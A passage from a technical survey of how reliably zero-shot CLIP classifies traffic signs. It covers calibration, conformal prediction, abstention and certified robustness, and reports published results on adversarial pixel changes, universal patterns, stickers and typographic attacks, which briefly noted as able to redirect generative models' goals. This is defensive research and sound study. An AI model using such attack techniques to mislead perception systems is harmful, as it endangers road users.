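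A related check tests the class names. *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (Kumar, Tuwani and colleagues, 2022) treats an unsuitable caption as an outlier and tests whether a new caption is compatible with those the model learned from. The paper reports that this made zero-shot classification more reliable on a medical example. For signs, such a check might flag a legal phrase that rarely appears in captions, but it would not detect that the sign in front of the car is missing from the list of classes.

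### Speed-limit displays on real roads

Production cars show how much the choice of what to count can matter. Intelligent speed assist displays the current speed limit using a camera, satellite navigation, map data or a combination. These systems are not CLIP, and some of their errors may come from a map rather than a misread sign.

To be approved under EU rules, such a system must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested three cars in 2026 and also counted how often the display was right when the limit changed. The worst car, an MG ZS, was right for 91.3 per cent of the distance but at only 74.3 per cent of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.4 and 90.3 per cent.

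Accuracy by distance and accuracy by reading can differ because one correct reading on a motorway counts for many miles. A drive might cover 90 miles of motorway at one speed limit, then 10 miles through towns where the limit changes nine times. A system that reads the motorway sign correctly and gets every later change wrong is right for 90 per cent of the distance but only one reading in ten. Overall accuracy on GTSRB has a similar weakness, since a classifier can score well by getting the common signs right even if it fails on all the rare ones.

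All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. In FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*, Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out such readings. A zero-shot classifier that chooses only from legal limits can't produce them. But when it misreads a sign, its answer is always a plausible limit, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

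### Is a confidence of 80 per cent right 80 per cent of the time?

A classifier could use its own predicted probability to decide when to abstain, but this works only if its probabilities are calibrated. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* that if a classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

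To measure calibration, they sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\,\bigr|$$

They then adjust the confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. Values of $T$ above 1 lower the confidence. In the earlier stop-sign example, a $T$ of 1.55 lowers the probability of "stop" from 95 to 87 per cent, and a $T$ of 3 lowers it to 68 per cent. Temperature scaling can reduce the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer but cannot correct it.

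Fitting $T$ normally takes labelled images of the task, which a zero-shot user may not have. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted it once per model on ImageNet and used the same value elsewhere. The table gives the ECE, in per cent, averaged over three other datasets:

| CLIP-type model | Training data | Unadjusted | $T$ from ImageNet | $T$ from the task's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
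| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

For two models examined closely, the best values of $T$ were about 1.55 and 1.35, so both models had been overconfident. Each model's best value hardly changed with the prompt or the dataset, even though the datasets had between 10 and 1,000 classes.

Other papers report better calibration for zero-shot CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that, after temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models are better calibrated than the other models tested, including fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and that the benefit carries over to unusual test images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the zero-shot model as naturally well calibrated. It finds that prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt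 vectors on labelled images, makes CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones.

These judgements are compatible with Levine's numbers. An error of 3 to 7 per cent is small compared with the 27 per cent of a model trained on far less data, but it is large for someone who wants to rely on a confidence of 99 per cent. The temperature is also specific to each model. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of body postures, found SigLIP's scores harder to turn into class probabilities than OpenCLIP's, because SigLIP is trained to score each image-text pair separately, without comparing it with other classes.

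None of this work measured traffic signs, and an ImageNet temperature may not suit them, because it shrinks all the margins by the same factor. If the vector for one sign matches too many images, the classifier will be overconfident in that answer and perhaps underconfident in others, and no single $T$ fixes both. A low ECE also doesn't imply a useful classifier. For example, a program that always answers with GTSRB's most common sign, at a confidence of 6 per cent, is almost perfectly calibrated.

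A car could also combine the probabilities from several frames, but their errors may not be independent, since rain on the lens, for example, affects every frame. If three frames each have a 10 per cent chance of a wrong reading, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent for independent errors, but 10 per cent if the frames always fail together. For this reason, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* simulates one setting for each series of sign images and carries that setting's image defects through all the frames.

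### Conformal prediction

Calibration is measured on past images and comes with no guarantee about new ones. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee of a limited kind, at the price of a less specific answer. In place of a single class, it outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a probability chosen in advance. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier. With the simple score that *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives as an example, the procedure is:

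1. Collect $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in building the classifier.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier attaches to the correct class. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Choose an error target $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
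4. For a new image, output every class with a score of at most $q$, or in other words a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 999 calibration images and an error target of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, since (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.97, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 3 per cent. For the stop sign in the earlier example, with probabilities of 95.2, 4.7 and 0.1 per cent, the output is "stop or no entry".

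The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. Leaving ties aside, that score is among the lowest 990 with a probability of exactly 99 per cent, and in that case the true class is in the set. This holds whatever the quality of the classifier, although a bad one produces large sets.

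### What the guarantee requires

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy on the road. GTSRB's images come from daytime drives in Germany in March, October and November, so a threshold based on them guarantees nothing at night or in Poland. Taking 999 consecutive images from the training set would also be a mistake, because they would show only about 33 physical signs. Taking one random frame from each of 999 different signs would be sounder, and the training set has enough signs for this.

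The calibration images must also not be used for tuning. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, warn that adapting CLIP to the labels of the calibration images breaks exchangeability, because the classifier then does better on those images than on new ones. Choosing prompts by their accuracy on the calibration images has the same effect on a smaller scale. The guarantee also doesn't cover unknown signs, because a sign that isn't on the class list can never be in the prediction set.

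The guaranteed 99 per cent is an average over repeated draws of calibration and test images. With 999 calibration images, the true coverage of a single threshold typically lies within about 0.3 points of the target. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) makes the same point about its own results, in which two methods with a target of 90 per cent covered 92.1 and 89.4 per cent of the signals. Those figures include only signals that the detector found. A conformal guarantee for a sign classifier would likewise not apply to signs that the detector missed.

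The average is also taken over all classes. A class with 60 of GTSRB's 12,630 test images makes up less than half a per cent of them, so the sets could omit the true sign for every image in two such classes and still include it for more than 99 per cent of all test images.

One remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class. With an error target of 1 per cent, this takes at least 99 calibration images per class. With fewer, the threshold's required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so every prediction set has to include the class. If each image must show a different physical sign, only the largest class in GTSRB has enough. A rare sign just added by writing a sentence has no calibration images, so requiring them removes much of the appeal of a zero-shot classifier.

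A set of labels can also include the right one and still be useless. The set "30, 50 or 80" identifies the sign as a speed limit, which was already clear from its shape. To be safe, the car could follow the lowest number, but on a fast road it would then brake hard for a limit that may not exist.

If the car acts only when the set has a single class and abstains otherwise, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the answers it acts on. For example, if 20 per cent of images get a single class, and the 1 per cent of images whose set misses the true class are all among them, then 5 per cent of the answers the car acts on are wrong.

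### How large the sets are for CLIP

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues applied the procedure to zero-shot CLIP on 15 datasets, none of traffic signs. They used half of each test set for calibration and repeated every experiment 20 times. Coverage came out almost exactly on target. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the number of classes per set:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Set size, 90% target | Set size, 95% target | Gap per class, 90% target |
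|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, simple score | 54.7 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 points |
| ViT-B/16, simple score | 63.8 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, adaptive score | 63.8 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 8.4 points |
| ViT-B/16, simple score with Conf-OT | 66.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 9.5 points |

The last column shows the average gap between each class's coverage and the target. With a gap of 10 points, a target of 90 per cent can mean 80 for one class and 100 for another. The adaptive score adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the correct one. It makes coverage a little more even across classes, but the prediction sets are almost twice as large.

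The team's own method, Conf-OT, processes the calibration and test images together and shifts their scores until each class gets about the same share of images as in the calibration set. It uses the calibration labels only to compute these shares, so it treats calibration and test images alike and coverage stays at the target level. This looks promising for signs because it would counteract a class vector that attracts too many images. However, it needs a batch of test images (as few as 8 or 16), and it relies on the mix of signs staying the same, which it doesn't between a motorway and a town centre.

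In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), standard conformal sets for CLIP ViT-B/16 at about 95 per cent coverage range in size from 1.4 classes on the easiest dataset to 24.7 on the hardest.

GTSRB would probably be one of the hard datasets. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the correct sign among its top five answers for only 65.9 per cent of images, so fixed-size sets would need more than five of the 43 signs to include the correct one even 90 per cent of the time. The closest published test on signs, *COLEP* (2024), calibrated on 973 GTSRB images with a target of 90 per cent, but it used a network trained on signs and covered only 12 sign types.

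Researchers are trying to fit the prediction sets to the individual image. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) point out in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* that a full guarantee for every kind of image is impossible, but a method can give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one. They found that weighting by CLIP's cosine similarity alone did not beat the ordinary method, but that applying a simple non-linear transformation to the similarities made the sets smaller on average and kept the overall guarantee.

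### Abstaining when two classifiers disagree

A classifier can also abstain when a second classifier disagrees with it. Multi-Shield, a system introduced in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024), runs an ordinary trained classifier and CLIP on the same image. If both predict the same class, Multi-Shield returns it, and otherwise it abstains. It is designed to catch adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a classifier fail. A change computed against one model may not work against the other.

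The check lowers accuracy on ordinary images because Multi-Shield rejects some correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and by 7 to 8 points on ImageNet. Only the ImageNet result shows the loss with a zero-shot CLIP model, because the one used for CIFAR-10 had been fine-tuned on that dataset.

Multi-Shield worked well against attacks on the trained classifier alone. Without it, one CIFAR-10 classifier got none of the attacked images right. With it, the system avoided an error on 91.8 per cent of them. All of these were abstentions, which Villani and colleagues count as successes. In a car, abstaining on a speed-limit sign would avoid a wrong reading but leave the limit unknown.

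An attacker who targets both models together can make them fail in the same way, even if their ordinary errors differ. Such an attack reduced the figure from 91.8 to 20.4 per cent. On ImageNet, it fell from 88–89 per cent to 17–33 per cent, only 4 to 7 points above the trained classifiers without any check.

For traffic signs, the bigger obstacle is how often the combined system would abstain on ordinary images. The winner of the 2011 competition classified 99.46 per cent of GTSRB's test images correctly, and the best of the five CLIP versions tested in 2021 classified 50.3 per cent correctly. The two can give the same answer on at most about 51 per cent of the images, so the combined system would abstain on at least 49 per cent to catch the winner's errors on 0.54 per cent. With EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+, which scored 67.7 per cent, the minimum would still be nearly a third.

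The benefit depends on how often CLIP repeats the trained classifier's mistakes. In an invented example, a trained classifier misreads 100 of 10,000 images, and a version of CLIP is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If CLIP's errors are unrelated to the classifier's and spread evenly over the other 42 signs, it repeats the wrong label on about one of the 100. The system then answers about 5,940 images and gets 0.02 per cent of them wrong. If CLIP instead repeats the wrong label on 30 of the 100, the error rate among the answers is 0.5 per cent, half the classifier's original 1 per cent, and the system still withholds about 40 per cent of the answers.

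Villani and colleagues do not report how often both models agreed on a wrong label for ordinary images. But different models shared errors in the tests on pedestrians and congestion described earlier, and both classifiers could easily mistake a blurred 80 sign for a 60. Checks based on visible features such as shape and colour, discussed later, may fail differently.

Anyone with both sets of predictions could measure the overlap in errors on GTSRB by counting how often CLIP chooses the same wrong sign as the trained classifier on the images that classifier gets wrong. The competition winner made about 68 errors on the test set. If CLIP repeated none of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of repeated mistakes would be 4.3 per cent, or higher if several of the 68 images show the same physical sign.

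## Can the answer be guaranteed against small changes to the image?

Small changes to an image can alter a zero-shot classifier's answer even when a person would still recognise the sign at once. The change may be a faint pattern computed to mislead the model, a sticker or shadow on the sign, or a misleading word in the picture. Tests measure how often particular changes alter the answer. A certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size will alter it, but the CLIP certificates described below cover only changes much smaller than a sticker.

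Part of the weakness lies in the small margins of the zero-shot head. To turn the answer from class $j$ into class $k$, a change to the image must move the embedding $z$ across the boundary between them. The distance to that boundary is

$$\frac{(w_j - w_k)\cdot z}{\lVert w_j - w_k \rVert}$$

If the margin is 0.03 and the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8, the distance is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 0.05, which is equivalent to turning the embedding by less than three degrees. The pixel change needed to turn it that far depends on the image encoder, and for CLIP it is very small.

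### Accuracy under computed changes

Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and many tests limit how far an attacker may change each value. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy under attack when that limit is 1. On fine-grained datasets, where the classes are varieties of one kind of object, accuracy fell from 71.8 to 0.3 per cent for ViT-B/32 and from 84.2 to 0.3 per cent for ViT-L/14. On general objects, both versions ended at 4.0 per cent, so the larger ViT-L/14 was no safer.

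Other tests limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that changes totalling 0.5 lowered CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy from 70.3 to 4.0 per cent. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image alters each value by a third of a grey level.

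Those attacks compute a new change for every image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested a single pattern applied to every image, which changes each pixel value by at most 12 grey levels. Averaged over nine CLIP-type encoders, it removed 89.4 per cent of the accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 63.4 per cent on ImageNet. At that average loss, an encoder that normally gets 50.3 per cent of the signs right, as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 does, would drop to about 5 per cent, slightly less than it would get by always answering with the most common sign.

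None of the nine encoders was used to compute the pattern, so keeping a model secret offers little protection if similar models are public. With the pattern added, ViT-L/14 labelled 76.0 per cent of the German signs as the ice warning. This may be because the pattern moves every image embedding in a similar direction, which would favour the same class each time, like the constant offsets described earlier.

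These experiments add the pattern to the image file. An attacker who can alter only the sign would find it harder to produce a change of a few grey levels that survives distance, weather and viewing angle.

### Stickers, shadows and written words

Changes to the sign itself are usually visible but cover only part of it. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four networks on GTSRB with simulated light, shadows and printed stickers, each computed to mislead a separate sign classifier. The four networks had trained on labelled signs, so the results are not zero-shot. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

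| Network | Unaltered signs | Light | Shadow | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 55.3 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 58.9 |

Even networks that read nearly every ordinary sign correctly misread a third to a half of those with stickers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried to make the networks more robust by training them to bring each image's features closer to OpenCLIP's text embedding of a description of the sign, such as its shape, colours and symbols. They removed the text part after training. This raised accuracy under every attack they tried, by as much as 12.5 percentage points for shadows. The gain for stickers was only 2 to 5 points, and the best network still misread about 31 per cent of signs with stickers.

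Huang and colleagues also computed a single patch that replaces part of the image. On GTSRB, it removed 93.7 per cent of zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on average. They favoured small patches but set no limit on the size, so we can't infer from this figure what a small sticker would do.

Fine-tuned generative models may withstand attacks better. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fine-tuned models lost under 8 per cent of their performance on average when attacked on driving tasks, compared with 33 to 74 per cent for conventional networks.

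Written words in an image are a special problem for models trained on captions, because they can pull the image embedding towards prompts containing the same words. A sticker reading "stop" on a yield sign might therefore raise the score of "a photo of a stop sign", even if the sticker is too small to hide the sign's shape. *Dyslexify* (2025) calls such manipulations typographic attacks and notes that they can also make generative models pursue a different goal from the one they were given.

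Several defences make CLIP less sensitive to written words. Some need further training, but *Dyslexify* needs none. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds the parts of the image encoder that carry information about written words and suppresses them when the model runs. On ordinary photographs of objects, this lowered the accuracy of three large versions of CLIP by 0 to 0.5 points.

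Accuracy could fall much more on speed-limit signs, which differ only in the number, because a defence that stops CLIP from reading a misleading sticker might also stop it from reading "60". The small losses on photographs of objects don't show whether this happens, since an encoder can recognise a dog without reading. Testing CLIP on speed-limit signs with and without the defence would measure the loss directly.

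### Versions of CLIP trained for robustness

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence against computed changes. At each step, the training program looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

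Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Two well-known versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, come from applying this to the finished model in a short round of fine-tuning on ImageNet images. TeCoA uses the ImageNet labels and FARE does not. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a new model, ΔCLIP, trained against such changes from the start on about a billion web images. Its table compares accuracy on unaltered images with accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to four grey levels. Accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 random images per dataset.

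| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Stanford Cars | Stanford Cars, attacked | EuroSAT | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 76.6 | 0 | 79.4 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP keeps most of its accuracy on photographs of everyday objects and nearly all of it on cars. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet, which would explain why they do so much worse on other datasets. ΔCLIP is also a larger network with a different training set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting adversarial training early.

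The EuroSAT columns may be the best guide to performance on traffic signs, since satellite images are similarly specialised. All three robust models lost much of their ordinary accuracy on EuroSAT, and under attack none did clearly better than guessing among the ten classes. ΔCLIP's success with cars may therefore not extend to signs, and the team did not test it on GTSRB.

Huang and colleagues did test TeCoA and FARE on GTSRB, in versions trained against changes of up to two grey levels. The table gives the share of each model's own accuracy that a single shared change removed, in per cent:

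| Type of shared change | Nine ordinary encoders, average | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 grey levels per value | 89.4 | 33.0 | 17.9 |
| Small total change, no limit per value | 92.1 | 71.0 | 46.4 |
| Patch of unrestricted size | 93.7 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

Adversarial training helped most against the type of change used in training and did nothing against patches, the tested change most like a sticker. The losses are also relative to each model's accuracy on unaltered images, so a model that recognises few signs to begin with can have a small loss and still be useless. The EuroSAT results suggest that TeCoA and FARE may well recognise fewer signs than the original CLIP.

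These robust accuracies were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that earlier defences looked strong until someone found an attack that broke them. A certificate removes this uncertainty because it covers every change within its radius.

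### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers come with a certified radius. It needs only the classifier's answers, so it works on networks too large for the exact verifiers discussed in the next section. The usual procedure, from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, goes as follows:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the random noise.
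2. Make a small number of copies of the image, add fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy, and classify them. The most frequent answer is the candidate.
3. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get the candidate's label.
4. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the candidate's true share of the votes.
5. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

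$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The inverse normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, gives the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. With a noise level of 0.25 and a $p$ of 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Any change to the image with a total size below 0.32 leaves the majority answer the same.

The guarantee holds because the vote depends on a whole cloud of noisy images. Changing the original image by $\delta$ shifts the cloud by $\delta$, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small shift can't change a distribution much. If the shift is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and a class that wins most of the votes in one must win many in the other. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to

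$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of size 0.2 cannot lower the share below 68 per cent, so the class keeps its majority. A change of size 0.32 could lower the share to 50 per cent, so the guarantee no longer holds at that size.

The radius grows slowly with the share of votes and is limited even when the vote is unanimous. If all 100,000 copies get the same label and the permitted chance of error is 0.1 per cent, $p$ is 0.99993.

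| Lower bound $p$ on the winner's share | Radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ | Radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.99993 (unanimous) | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The procedure allows a chance of error because it estimates the true vote shares from a sample. An unlucky sample can make $p$ too high, which makes the radius too large. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, though the user can make the chance of error very small by taking more copies.

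Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if the votes stay the same, but in practice they change. CLIP learned from clean images, and Nirala and colleagues found that its certified accuracy dropped considerably as they raised the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers generally perform poorly because the underlying classifier can't handle random noise, which is why earlier work trained classifiers on noisy images.

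Another remedy is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* does this for CLIP with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Its guaranteed accuracy was higher than the accuracy rival defences achieved in tests against actual attacks. Cleaning can, however, change what a sign says, because a diffusion model fills in missing detail with something plausible, and several numbers are plausible on a small, blurred speed-limit sign. If it turned most noisy copies of a 60 into an 80, the smoothed classifier would return "80" with a certificate.

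### Certifying a new list of prompts

A certificate for a zero-shot classifier applies to one set of prompts, so any change of wording makes the old radii invalid. Repeating the certification takes another 100,000 passes through the image encoder for each image. Nirala and colleagues developed Open Vocabulary Certification to avoid this. They tested it with two versions of CLIP and one of OpenCLIP on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, not on traffic signs.

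They first tried to reuse the certificates of similar prompts. An existing method does this for compressed networks, which give almost the same answers as the originals. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of the noisy copies, the new one has a radius of at least

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta)$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the radius shrinks only from 0.32 to 0.31. The team expected prompts with similar embeddings to behave like compressed copies of each other. For ImageNet, they treated 70 of OpenAI's 80 templates as known and 10 as new. But even when two templates' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98, the winning class often had very different shares of the votes. The margin bound for rewording also fails to cover most answers at that similarity.

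Comparing the answers worked better than comparing the embeddings. For each image, the adapted method classifies 10,000 noisy copies with the new template and looks for a known template whose answers differ on less than 1 per cent of them. At a noise level of 0.25, such a template existed for about 30 per cent of the images. The rest needed the full procedure, which limited the saving. With CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certification became 1.32 times as fast at that noise level, but slightly slower at a noise level of 1.

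In a zero-shot classifier, the prompts don't affect the image embeddings, so the 100,000 noisy copies of an image have the same embeddings whatever the classes are called. Nirala and colleagues stored these embeddings once. To certify a new list of prompts, the program embeds the prompts, takes their dot products with the stored vectors and counts the votes again. This gives exactly the same radius as the full procedure, but takes 1.44 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 67. Most of the 1.44 seconds is spent reading the vectors from disk.

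| CLIP version | Full procedure, seconds per image | Speed-up with stored embeddings | Speed-up with the Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 46× | 136× |
| ViT-B/32 | 35.0 | 70× | 217× |
| ViT-B/16 | 146.5 | 286× | 975× |
| RN50x16 | 578.5 | 1,012× | 2,494× |

Storing the vectors takes 204.8 megabytes per image for ResNet-50, so the team also tried fitting a multivariate normal distribution to them and storing only its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Because the head is linear, the class scores then also follow a normal distribution, with mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$, and the program can draw scores from it directly. This takes 8.4 megabytes per image and is about 137 times as fast as the full procedure for ResNet-50.

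The approximation gives no proof, however, because real embeddings may not be normally distributed. For large radii, it sometimes returned a higher value than the full procedure. Lowering $p$ by 1 per cent almost always prevented this in the team's tests, but the team has no bound on the error for other images. The approximation can therefore be used to screen many candidate prompts, and the stored embeddings to compute a certificate when one is needed.

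The method would make it practical to certify many prompt lists on the same GTSRB test images. With ViT-B/32 and the team's graphics card, the first run over all 12,630 images would take about five days and use 1.3 terabytes of storage. Each additional list of 43 prompts would take under two hours.

Storing the embeddings doesn't help a moving car, because they belong to particular images and each camera frame is a new image. The first certificate for a new image takes the full 35 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 500 metres. Faster hardware and fewer noisy copies would shorten this, but each sign would still need thousands of passes through the encoder.

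### What a radius of 0.32 means for a real sign

Nirala and colleagues added the noise after CLIP's preprocessing, so their radii, including the 0.32, are in normalised units. After resizing the image, the preprocessing scales the colour values to run from 0 to 1, subtracts an average and divides by about 0.27. A radius of 0.32 is therefore only about 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. When they added the noise to the original images instead, they found certification "very limited".

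An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If a change is spread evenly over all of them, each value may move by

$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 0.27 \times 255 \approx 0.06 \text{ grey levels}$$

before the certificate runs out. A camera that stores whole grey levels already rounds each value by about 0.3 grey levels on average (root mean square), five times as much. If the change is all in one place, the same radius lets a single colour value of a single pixel move by 22 grey levels.

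Ordinary changes on the road are much larger. The table compares some of them with the radius of 0.32, in the same units:

| Change to the image | Size in normalised units | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 1 grey level | 5.6 | 18 |
| Every value shifts by 10 grey levels, as in slightly brighter light | 56 | 176 |
| A sticker on 1 per cent of the pixels shifts values by half their range | 72 | 224 |

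A higher noise level wouldn't make the guarantee large enough. At a noise level of 1, the highest that Nirala and colleagues tested, the radius is 3.8 even when all 100,000 copies get the same label. So no image in their tests could have been certified against a shift of one grey level in every value. Attacks with changes of that size reduced CLIP's accuracy to almost zero.

The classifier can cope with noise much larger than the radius. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise typically moves each value by about 17 grey levels, and its total size is about 97, some 300 times the radius. Random noise points in no particular direction, so most of it has little effect on the comparison between two classes, whereas a deliberate change can be made entirely in the direction that affects it most. The certificate has to cover that worst case, so a change outside the radius is not necessarily harmful. For example,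 although the certificate doesn't guarantee it, a slightly brighter image will often get the same answer.

Tests on traffic signs show that voting over noisy copies of an image is no substitute for a certificate that covers changes as large as the one made. MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tried such a vote as one of their defences on GTSRB. On signs with stickers, it changed the four networks' accuracy by +0.4, −0.7, −6.0 and −6.6 points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by up to 3.7 points.

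### Which classifier, and which answer?

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the vote. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes how smoothing replaces the original model with a new one and certifies the new one. Plain CLIP, run once on the clean image, has no guarantee and may give a different answer from the smoothed classifier. A car that used plain CLIP for speed could not rely on radii computed for the smoothed classifier.

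A wrong answer can have a larger radius than a correct one. Suppose 95 per cent of the noisy copies of a blurred 80 sign get the label "60". With $p = 0.95$, the radius is 0.41, compared with 0.32 for a correct answer given to 90 per cent of noisy copies. A classifier that labelled every noisy image as an ice warning would have the largest possible radius for images from all 43 classes.

A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius. In an invented example, a smoothed classifier certifies its answers for 70 of 100 signs at a radius of 0.32, but 25 of those answers are wrong. Its certified accuracy at that radius is therefore 45 per cent, although it gives a guarantee for 70 per cent of the signs. A list of radii alone would not show this difference. On GTSRB,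 the certified accuracy of zero-shot CLIP would probably be low at any radius, since it misclassifies many clean signs and noise makes the task harder.

### A guarantee against stickers

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so a better guarantee would cover any change within a small area, anywhere in the image, rather than limit the total change. For ordinary classifiers, one known method does this by classifying narrow strips of the image instead of noisy copies, then taking a vote. A small sticker touches only some of the strips, so the votes from the rest don't change.

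A classifier can label an image 224 pixels wide by voting on 224 vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide and starting one pixel to the right of the last, with strips at the edge wrapping around. A square sticker 22 pixels wide, about 1 per cent of the image, can touch at most 22 + 20 − 1 = 41 strips. In the worst case, all 41 switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 82 votes. A lead of more than 82 votes therefore guarantees the answer against any sticker of that size, whatever is printed on it.

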